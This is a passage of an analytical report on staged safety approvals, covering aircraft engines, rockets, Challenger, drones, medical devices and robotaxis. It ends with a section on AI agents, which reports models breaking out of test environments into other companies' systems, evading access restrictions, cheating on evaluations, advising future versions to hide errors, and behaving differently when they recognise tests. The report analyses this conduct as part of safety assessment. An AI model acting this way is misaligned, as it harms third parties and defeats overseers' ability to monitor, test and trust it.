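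Engine shutdowns are a good leading indicator because they are frequent enough to count and rarely hurt anyone. The rules are meant to prevent the loss of both engines far from land. If the engines fail independently, the chance of this on a given flight rises with the diversion time and with the square of the shutdown rate. On an eight-hour flight, it is at most about one in 12 million at the 120-minute limits and one in 52 million at the 180-minute limits. The FAA therefore allowed longer diversions only for engines reliable enough to lower the calculated risk.

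The calculation leaves out anything that stops both engines at once. The FAA describes two twin-engine airliners that landed without power, one in 1983 because it had taken on too little fuel and one in 2001 because its crew did not know about a fuel leak. Reliable engines could not have prevented either event. The 2007 rule required a low-fuel alert, but exempted existing twin-engine designs seeking approval for up to 180 minutes. The FAA's programme also covered fire suppression, electrical power and maintenance, so the shutdown rate was never the only condition.

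The FAA continues to monitor engines after approval. If the worldwide shutdown rate of an approved model rises above its limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers how they will bring it down, and it can withdraw the approval. It is more cautious about judging a single airline by its rate. With a limit of one shutdown in 100,000 engine-hours, an airline with 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, can have seven shutdowns a year and stay below the limit. An airline with ten such aircraft exceeds it after one. Even if the smaller airline's engines were twice as reliable as required, it would exceed the limit in about 31% of years. The FAA therefore looks at the cause of each shutdown, and it reduces the permitted diversion time or revokes the approval if it finds a common fault in how the airline runs its programme.

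Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 of these extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to one per 100,000 engine-hours or lower, half the rate the FAA had thought possible. The FAA gives much of the credit to its design and maintenance requirements. Engines might have improved anyway, but the limits gave manufacturers a strong reason to fix the cause of each shutdown, since a poor rate could close profitable routes.

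### The Boeing 777's test programme

Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day in service, before it had any service record. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) allowed this if Boeing met five requirements. Boeing had to design the engines to prevent shutdowns, whereas earlier designers only had to ensure that the aircraft could survive one. It also had to eliminate the causes of shutdowns on previous aircraft, pass additional tests, show no more failures in testing than approved aircraft would have, and fix every relevant problem before approval. The tests included 3,000 simulated flights for the engine and 1,000 real flights for the complete aircraft.

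Two commenters on the plan objected to approval without service experience. One proposed a compromise of approval for 120 minutes at first and for 180 minutes after 20,000 engine-hours for engines based on existing technology, or 50,000 for new technology. Another commenter pointed out that no test programme could demonstrate such low shutdown rates with enough confidence. The FAA agreed, so it left a numerical shutdown limit out of the conditions.

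The arithmetic supports them both. Even if each of the 1,000 flights had lasted five hours, the two engines would have run for only 10,000 engine-hours. By the zero-failure bound, 10,000 hours without a shutdown rules out only rates above one per 3,300 hours, which is 15 times the 180-minute limit. The 50,000 hours in the compromise would not have been enough either, because even with no shutdowns, the true rate could still be three times the limit.

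The FAA instead relied on the claim that most early engine problems came from basic mistakes in design or manufacture, which thorough testing could find, and that random failures contributed little. On aircraft that had gone through the approval process, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 flights. If one engine has a basic design fault, the others probably have it too, so testing one engine can reveal it without measuring a failure rate. But if a manufacturing fault affects one engine in 20, a single test engine has a 95% chance of not having it.

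The FAA also cited the Airbus A320. Four months after that aircraft entered service, its shutdown rate was seven times the 180-minute limit, and it took another year to fall below the limit. The A320 had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and the early rate was high because the fleet had run for only about 7,000 engine-hours when the first one occurred. A bad early rate can therefore mislead, but two shutdowns are also too few to establish that the engines had been reliable enough from the start.

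The 777's tests included eight diversions of 180 minutes on one engine and 90 flights with United Airlines staff, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA granted the full 180 minutes. European regulators allowed the same aircraft only 120 minutes at first, so European airlines had to complete a year at that level.

An FAA review in the Federal Register (2003) found that a more thorough inspection of the test engines could have revealed most of the 777's early engine failure modes. After the 3,000-flight tests, engineers took the engines apart and recorded worn or damaged parts, but they classed these as minor deviations, so nobody had to investigate how the damage might progress. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The FAA responded by requiring a complete teardown and an analysis of what each abnormality could lead to.

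The 777 case is therefore good evidence that a well-designed test programme can find faults, but weaker evidence that engineers will recognise them. Even if engineers misjudged a fault, the aircraft could still reach an airport after one engine shut down.

### Counting successful rocket launches

Rockets fly much less often than airliners, so a launch agency has to make decisions after very few flights. NASA sorts rockets that carry its robotic missions into three risk categories. NASA's *Risk Classification Fact Sheet* (2023) describes the high-risk category as new rockets with little or no flight history, and the medium-risk category as rockets with a limited history of success, which represents a demonstrated reliability of 89%.

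An earlier NASA scheme, from 2005, shows how agencies can require less analysis of rockets with more successful flights. NASA could accept a rocket as low-risk after 14 consecutive successes, and certification then required no more testing or verification. A manufacturer that already had a low-risk rocket could qualify a related one after only three consecutive successes, but this route required NASA audits, engineering reviews of the subsystems and a full risk assessment. The most valuable spacecraft could fly only on low-risk rockets, while the least critical could fly on a rocket's first launch. This let new rockets build a record without putting the most valuable spacecraft at risk.

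In the 2005 scheme, 14 successes represent "95% demonstrated reliability at 50% confidence". A rocket that fails on one launch in 20 has about an even chance of 14 straight successes, so 14 successes do not rule out a much less reliable rocket. The table shows the reliability that different runs of successes support.

| Successful launches in a row | Reliability supported at 50% confidence | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
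|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 79% | 37% |
| 6 | 89% | 61% |
| 14 | 95% | 81% |
| 59 | 99% | 95% |

The 89% in NASA's current medium-risk category matches the reliability that six consecutive successes demonstrate at 50% confidence. Such a low confidence level may be sensible for a spacecraft, since waiting for 59 launches would take years and a failure would cost money but kill no one. It would be a poor choice for a vehicle that carries passengers.

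Besides successful launches, NASA's 2005 scheme required instruments on the rocket to check the design and measure its performance, and a process for resolving anomalies after each flight. A launch failure did not automatically cancel a certification, provided that a NASA review board agreed with the cause and the correction. That may be reasonable if the correction works, but the correction changes the rocket, so earlier successes are weaker evidence about later flights.

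The Vulcan rocket, built by United Launch Alliance, shows why the data from each flight matter. The US Space Force required two flights before certifying it for national security missions. On the second, in October 2024, a nozzle fell off one of the solid-fuel boosters and the rocket briefly veered off course. *US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket* attributes the loss of the nozzle to a manufacturing defect. The investigation delayed the decision, and the Space Force certified Vulcan in March 2025.

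In February 2026 another booster malfunctioned about 20 seconds after liftoff. The main engines compensated and the satellites reached orbit, so the launch would have counted as another success in a simple tally. The Space Force nevertheless stopped launching national security missions on Vulcan until it had resolved the problem (Breaking Defense, *Space Force pauses national security launches on Vulcan*, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pauses Vulcan Missions* notes that officials had not confirmed a link between the two malfunctions. If they were linked, Vulcan was certified before engineers had fully corrected the fault.

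### Challenger and the meaning of a success

NASA did the opposite with the Space Shuttle. By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On the next launch, Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds and all seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it.

Twenty-four successful flights were weak evidence of safety on their own, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with a failure rate of almost 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. If the engineers were right, the Shuttle still had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely, so its record gave little reason to prefer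 either estimate.

The boosters did provide more informative evidence, because NASA recovered them after launches and inspectors could examine them. They found that hot gas had eroded O-rings on several flights. In one case the erosion went about a third of the way through, which NASA described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. The damage showed that engineers did not understand how the joint behaved, so they could not predict how much worse the erosion could get.

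The damage was also more common at lower temperatures. The commission reported that it had occurred on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the temperature cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. The night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only among the damaged flights, where the pattern was hard to see. They left out the 17 undamaged flights, all of which had joint temperatures above 63°F.

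The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F, far colder than at any earlier shuttle launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had recommended against launching below 53°F, but the company's managers overruled them. Even a perfect record in warm weather would have been weak evidence about a launch this cold.

In both the Challenger and 777 cases, inspectors recorded damage, and people with the authority to investigate further classed it as acceptable. The consequences differed because the 777 had a second engine and a route planned in case one failed. The Shuttle had a backup O-ring in each joint, but since 1982 NASA had listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, because the backup might not seal.

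### Small drones

Regulators can accept more uncertainty about a small drone because a crash can do only limited harm. The FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Flirtey Inc. Flirtey F4.5 Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) covers a 38-pound delivery drone, with one pilot supervising up to 20 at a time. Flirtey shows that the drone is safe mainly by flying it, and the criteria do not require the FAA to examine how the company developed the software.

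The European Union Aviation Safety Agency suggested requiring a structured development process for critical software. The FAA declined because it wanted to test the whole system and considered a successful test enough for such a low-risk aircraft. Koopman and Wagner would want evidence of engineering rigour as well as test results for a self-driving car. The FAA's approach would be hard to defend for a vehicle that could kill several people at once.

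ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), an industry standard for these tests, covers only electric drones that stay within 400 feet of the ground, avoid open-air crowds and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. Flirtey's drone has about 970 foot-pounds at cruising speed. If it fell from 400 feet without air resistance, it would gain about 15,000 more and still be under the limit.

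The tests need at least three aircraft, and their configuration must not change during the programme. The demonstration fails if a drone crashes or makes an unplanned landing outside the recovery zone even once. In separate tests, the operator deliberately causes likely failures, such as a lost radio link, and the drone must stay under control and inside its permitted area. The FAA also wants pilots of average skill at the controls, so that a test pilot's talent does not hide a weakness in the drone.

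The number of test hours a drone needs depends on how likely a crash is to hit somebody where it will fly. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone flies 1,000 hours without a crash. That supports an upper limit of about one crash in 330 hours. If one crash in 1,000 over farmland hits somebody, the limit on injuries is about one in 330,000 hours. Over a suburb, where a crash might be 100 times as likely to hit somebody, the drone would need 100,000 hours without a crash to support the same limit on injuries.

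The FAA first proposed to base the testing on population density. In the final criteria for Flirtey's drone, it based the testing on the operating limits the company describes, which can cover airspace and weather as well as the people below. A company that asks to fly in easier conditions can therefore face an easier test, but its approval restricts the drone to those conditions.

### Medical devices and gradual drift

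Most medical devices that need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reach the market through a comparison with an earlier device. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may have got there the same way.

Small losses can build up along such a chain. If each new version of a program that detects tumours is allowed to miss up to two percentage points more than its predecessor, and the first version finds 95% of tumours, the tenth successor could find only 75%, even though every version passed its comparison. Requiring each version to be no worse than the last has a similar problem when the evidence is uncertain. If an assessor is 90% sure that each change does no harm, and the doubts are independent, the chance that ten changes in a row are all harmless is about 35%.

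The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR metal-on-metal hip implant without a clinical trial, and the manufacturer recalled it in 2010 after an unusually large number of patients needed repeat surgery. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its clearance through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Manufacturers had stopped selling some of these devices because they performed badly. The comparisons showed that the implant resembled older products, but they never showed that its combination of parts was safe.

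In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve future changes to software that developers expect to retrain. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. Approval covers later versions that follow the plan, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need one.

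Such a plan can limit drift if it contains a fixed standard. If every version must find at least 93% of tumours on a suitable test, the requirement is the same after ten updates. As another safeguard, when another manufacturer compares its device with one that has a change plan, the law requires it to use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan.

Even with a fixed standard, a version that falls short can pass by luck. Suppose a retrained version finds only 90% of tumours, and the manufacturer tests it on 200 patients with tumours. It has about a 9% chance of passing by reaching 93%. If the manufacturer produces ten equally poor versions and tests each on 200 new patients, there is more than a 60% chance that at least one will pass. An advance plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each one, for the same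 reason that a road test needs a stopping rule.

### Permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether companies may carry passengers and charge them. Companies can therefore reduce supervision and expand commercially at different times.

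On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

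The DMV said it suspended Cruise mainly because the cars were unsafe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. In particular, it said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed that account, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to the national road safety agency.

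Under a staged permit system, regulators can respond only to harm they know about. California's system let the DMV stop the service within weeks, before Cruise had expanded much further. But it relied on the company for evidence about a serious incident when the company had the most to lose by providing it. The earlier expansion also shows that regulators can loosen restrictions shortly before deciding to tighten them.

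The state has since moved to strengthen the rules. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In 2025, the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for an ordinary car. Driving that far without a crash rules out only crash rates above about 60 per million miles, which is about 15 times the rate of police-reported crashes that the insurance institute's researchers found for human drivers in robotaxi areas. The requirement can keep out unprepared companies, but other evidence is needed to show that a company's cars are safe.

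International rules have also advanced in steps, sometimes with very little operational evidence. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, allowed cars to drive themselves in their lane at up to 60 kilometres per hour on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In 2022 regulators raised the limit to 130 and allowed lane changes, although at that time Honda had planned to lease only 100 such cars in Japan and Mercedes-Benz had just begun selling its first in Germany. This was a large step, because a car at 130 kilometres per hour has almost five times as much kinetic energy as one at 60. UN regulators have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving that includes a safety case and monitoring in service.

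Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. These powers address the problem that Cruise exposed, but they have no track record yet because the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

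### What separated success from failure

One difference between past approvals is whether the evidence for a step could have revealed a bad system. A simple check is to calculate how many failures a system exactly at the allowed failure rate would be expected to have during the required period. By the zero-failure bound, a record with no failures supports 95% confidence that the system is within the limit only if that number is at least three. If the number is much less than one, even a system well over the limit will usually pass.

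| Decision | Amount of evidence | Limit or claim | Failures expected at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120-minute airliner approval | 250,000 engine-hours | 1 shutdown in 20,000 hours | 12.5 |
| 180-minute airliner approval | 250,000 engine-hours | 1 shutdown in 50,000 hours | 5 |
| NASA's 2005 low-risk category | 14 launches | 1 failure in 20 launches | 0.7 |
| Boeing 777 flight tests, if each flight lasted five hours | 10,000 engine-hours | 1 shutdown in 50,000 hours | 0.2 |
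| California's proposed minimum | 50,000 miles | Human rate of police-reported crashes | 0.2 |
| Shuttle before Challenger | 24 flights | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 0.0002 |

Of the approvals in the table, only those for airliners required a record that could measure the thing being limited. This was possible because the FAA counted engine shutdowns, which were common, and had a reason to believe that fewer shutdowns meant fewer crashes. The other decisions had to rely on something besides the count. The 777 approval relied on a detailed search for design faults and on the plane's second engine. NASA put less valuable payloads on unproven rockets. The Shuttle's managers made an extremely demanding claim from very few flights, and the engineering evidence that should have made up for the short record contradicted the claim.

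Successful programmes also treated a malfunction as evidence even when nothing serious followed. An engine shutdown counts towards the shutdown rate even if the airliner lands safely, and the Space Force grounded Vulcan after a mission that had delivered its satellites. The Shuttle programme recorded damage to its seals, but further damage seemed more acceptable after each safe landing. The programmes differed in what people had agreed to count as evidence, and to some extent in whether they had agreed on it before facing commercial or political pressure to continue.

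The size of the step mattered too. An airline that moved from 120 to 180 minutes flew the same aircraft and engines for longer over water, so its earlier record was directly relevant. Challenger's launch in the cold and the UN's increase from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour both involved conditions for which the earlier record provided much less evidence. The UN change has not led to a disaster comparable with Challenger, but few cars have used it, so that is weak support for the decision.

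Finally, a regulator needs to be able to reverse a step, and to learn in time that it should. The FAA can shorten a permitted diversion time without grounding an airline, so it can more easily act on a moderate warning. California could halve a fleet or suspend a permit, but only after it found out about the dragging. Implants are harder still to reverse, because removing a recalled device from a patient requires another operation. Regulators need more of the evidence before a step when the harm it could cause is harder to reverse.

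These cases are not a random sample of stepwise approvals, because disasters and famous successes attract investigation, while a programme that approved a mediocre system and was lucky may leave no record. Aircraft engines also suit stepwise approval unusually well, since thousands of nearly identical machines do the same job for many hours and fail in ways that engineers can inspect. An approval process for software that changes every week would need substitutes for several of these advantages to achieve the same results.

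## What field evidence can show about general-purpose AI agents

General-purpose AI agents have almost none of the advantages that made aircraft engines suited to stepwise approval. Such an agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a command line, to work on whatever task a user gives it, sometimes for hours or days.

### How agents differ from taxis

A general-purpose agent has no fixed operational domain because each user decides what it does, whereas a robotaxi company can list the streets and weather its cars will meet. An agent's success also varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's own researchers use agents, reports that the agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run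 models for users. If a team moved all its agents from monitoring to writing this code, their failure rate would rise from 21% to 75% with no change to the software.

New model versions arrive quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests retesting even an unchanged model if it gains a new tool or can take in more text at once, since either change can give it new abilities.

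Copies of one agent also share its flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 took part. If one flaw determines what every copy does, 1,200 copies in the same situation provide little more evidence than a few.

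Finally, an agent could do far more harm than any incident in its record. Suppose an agent causes $1,000 of damage once in 1,000 tasks and $10 billion of damage once in 100 million tasks. The small incidents cost an average of $1 per task and the huge one costs $100, so the huge one accounts for 99% of the expected harm. Yet a record of 10 million tasks has about a 90% chance of not including it. This is less of a problem for car crashes, because one crash rarely kills more than a few people.

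### Why a large test is impractical here too

METR measures agents by their time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve to the results. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. In March, METR (2026) had already estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

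Testing agents on longer tasks soon requires a great deal of work. To show that it fails on no more than 1% of week-long tasks, an agent would have to complete about 300 different ones without a failure, according to the zero-failure bound. If one expert spent a 40-hour week on each task to establish how long it takes, that step alone would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in a million would require about 3 million tasks.

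METR extended its tests in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, agents would reach the limit of a test with tasks up to four times as long in about seven months. They did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

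Agents can also get a good score without doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how testers treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts. METR (2026) detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

Field records can correct benchmark results. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Even in October, the agents completed fewer than half of these tasks unaided, though the tasks were far shorter than a working week. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated both the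 success rates and the task lengths, and its staff chose which tasks to hand over. But METR also describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### When good behaviour carries no information

A field record provides evidence of an agent's competence, because an agent that cannot do a task will fail whether or not anyone is watching. It may provide much less evidence about whether the agent would misuse its abilities. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a system that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless in tests and act differently in use.

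Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that an agent is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well whenever anyone observes it and would cause harm otherwise. The alternative is that it is safe and always behaves well. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if the agent is safe, divided by the chance of the same evidence if it is deceptive. Both kinds of agent are certain to behave well in an observed session, so the ratio is one. After a good session, the chance that the agent is deceptive is

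(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%

It is still 10% after 3 billion good sessions. The zero-failure bound remains correct for observed sessions, but it says nothing about the others.

Now suppose a deceptive agent slips once in 1,000 observed sessions. The ratio rises to 1/0.999, or about 1.001. One good session lowers the assessor's belief that the agent is deceptive only from 10% to 9.99%, but the ratios multiply over many sessions.

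| Good sessions in a row | Chance of deception if a deceptive agent never slips | If it slips once in 1,000 sessions | If it slips once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9% | 9.99% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.0005% | 9.9% |
| 1 million | 10% | Almost 0% | 3.9% |

A ratio slightly above one is therefore enough, provided that each session gives the agent a new opportunity to slip. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times does not provide new opportunities. The assessor also has to justify the assumed slip rate. Without evidence about that rate, a conservative assessor would have to assume that a deceptive agent never slips, and the estimate would stay at 10%.

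The ratio can fall below one. If a safe agent makes a visible, innocent mistake once in 1,000 sessions, and a deceptive agent is careful enough never to make one under observation, then 1,000 sessions without a mistake raise the probability that an agent is deceptive from 10% to 23%. Salako and Zhao's assessor lost confidence after a very long clean record for a similar reason.

A single bad session can be much more informative than a good one. If a deceptive agent slips once in 1,000 sessions and a safe agent does something that looks the same once in 10,000, one such event raises a 10% chance of deception to 53%. Investigators may then be able to find out whether the agent is deceptive.

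### Whether models recognise tests

This argument matters only if models can distinguish tests from real use. In March 2025, Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the evaluation in its written reasoning in 33% of runs of one version of a test, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. Later that year, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1–2% for the same model and 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. The gap between the two figures for Claude shows how much the rate depends on the test.

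Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, also reported that removing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding awareness made it less common. UA.News notes in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that Apollo's research with OpenAI also found that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. For those models, good behaviour in a recognisable test was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

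Newer measurements cover more models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts from tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

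By a rough calculation, this improvement in score from 0.76 to 0.89 could let a deceptive model act in about 9% of real sessions instead of about 2%, with no greater risk of exposure in a test. The calculation assumes that the model's ratings follow bell curves of equal width for tests and for real use. It also assumes that the model acts only when a session looks real enough that it would mistake no more than one test in 1,000 for real use.

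Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. The study's real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The researchers also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models that write that they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. This seems to conflict with Hobbhahn's result, but what a model writes about a test may be a poor guide to whether recognition affects it. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognition, and safety-related behaviour changed. In at least one assessment, an outside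 evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Evidence that could separate the hypotheses

An assessor needs the kind of evidence that a safe agent would be much more likely to produce than a deceptive one. Some of this evidence may come from inside the model. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests than with real users, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. If this also worked on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it, good behaviour after the adjustment would be much stronger evidence of safety than good behaviour without it.

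Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and an internal check raises an alarm for 90% of deceptive agents and 5% of safe ones. If the check raises no alarm, the chance of deception falls to 1.2%. It would take about 2,250 sessions without misbehavior to lower the chance that far if a deceptive agent misbehaved in one session in 1,000. But the 90% detection rate is hard to establish. Researchers can measure it on models they have trained to deceive, but deception that arises by accident may look different inside the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that neither current capability tests nor auditing games, in which investigators search for a planted flaw, strongly support claims that a model has no hidden dangerous tendencies. Anthropic was only "moderately confident" when it made such a claim about its Mythos Preview model.

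Training records could also help. Apollo Research proposes that independent experts review training runs, where they could look for signs that the process rewarded concealment. OpenAI has published one example of what such a review might find. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users, which a test of the finished model could easily miss.

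Developers can also make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having a new model write another. This leaves fewer clues that the model is being tested, but some remain. Li and colleagues found traces of the original model even after they regenerated the last nine messages.

### How likely deliberate deception is

One argument for a low prior on deception is that developers train models on tasks that last a week at most, which should teach the models to take quick rewards rather than pursue hidden long-term plans. Redwood Research adds that a coherent harmful goal may survive training only in a model with strong covert abilities. If so, evidence that a model lacks those abilities would also be evidence against deception, although Redwood wants developers to justify such beliefs more carefully.

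Several known failures are consistent with agents overreaching in pursuit of a goal rather than acting from malice. When one of OpenAI's models worked around a security control, it openly told the user what it was doing. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, says that a Cloud Security Alliance report after the Hugging Face attack described goal-driven behaviour, not malicious intent, as perhaps the largest risk. An agent that overreaches in this way will probably also do so when observed, in which case ordinary field evidence can show how often it happens.

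The disagreement is mostly about the prior. If the likelihood ratio is one, an assessor who starts with a 10% chance of deception can never be more than 90% confident that the agent is safe. An assessor who starts with 0.1% could reach 99.9%, and most of the remaining work would concern ordinary failures. A 0.1% chance of deception may be acceptable for an agent that drafts emails but too high for one that could cause a catastrophe. The known cases offer only limited support for a low prior, because failures that happen in the open are the easiest to find.

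### Staged release in practice

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, withdrew it and later restored it. During the first period of access, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly. Earlier models had usually stopped at such obstacles. Their good record depended partly on giving up, so it was not good evidence of how a more persistent model would behave.

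OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to keep following instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually may lead to an unacceptable result. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

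Restricted use clearly revealed problems that tests had missed, and OpenAI withdrew access. The evidence for restoring access is weaker. The replay used the kinds of incident that had shaped the safeguards, so it could show whether the safeguards caught familiar failures but not how they would handle new ones. The replayed model also did not always attempt the same action again. OpenAI did not say how many sessions followed the restart, so outsiders cannot use the finding of "no serious circumvention" to calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

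OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The next day, it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a separate test, as Transformer reports in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A good record in one closely monitored setting had provided little evidence of what was happening elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI restricted both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what it would do. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a release to selected organisations first and to paying customers soon after. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cybersecurity abilities. Such a group can show how those abilities work when used carefully, but it provides little evidence about what criminals would do with them. Giving the public access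 would therefore change the operational domain, even if the model stayed the same.

OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This shows that a bad internal test result can stop a release even at a company under strong commercial pressure. To learn how often such tests miss problems, we would also need to compare their results with later records from use.

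### When containment fails

Staged release assumes that the first stage is safe because the developer has contained the system. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 undermined that assumption. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI took more than a week to notice. After this came to light, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that a miscommunication had left 141,006 runs with open internet access. In three of them, its models had broken into real organisations' systems. One model recognised that its target was real and stopped, while the other two carried on.

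Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. If every run carried that risk, the first 1,000 would have had a 98% chance of passing without such an incident. A clean record over those runs would therefore have been little evidence that the test environment was cut off from the internet. An engineer could have checked by trying to reach the internet from inside it. Anthropic's runs also varied, so the risk could have been much higher than average in a few kinds of test.

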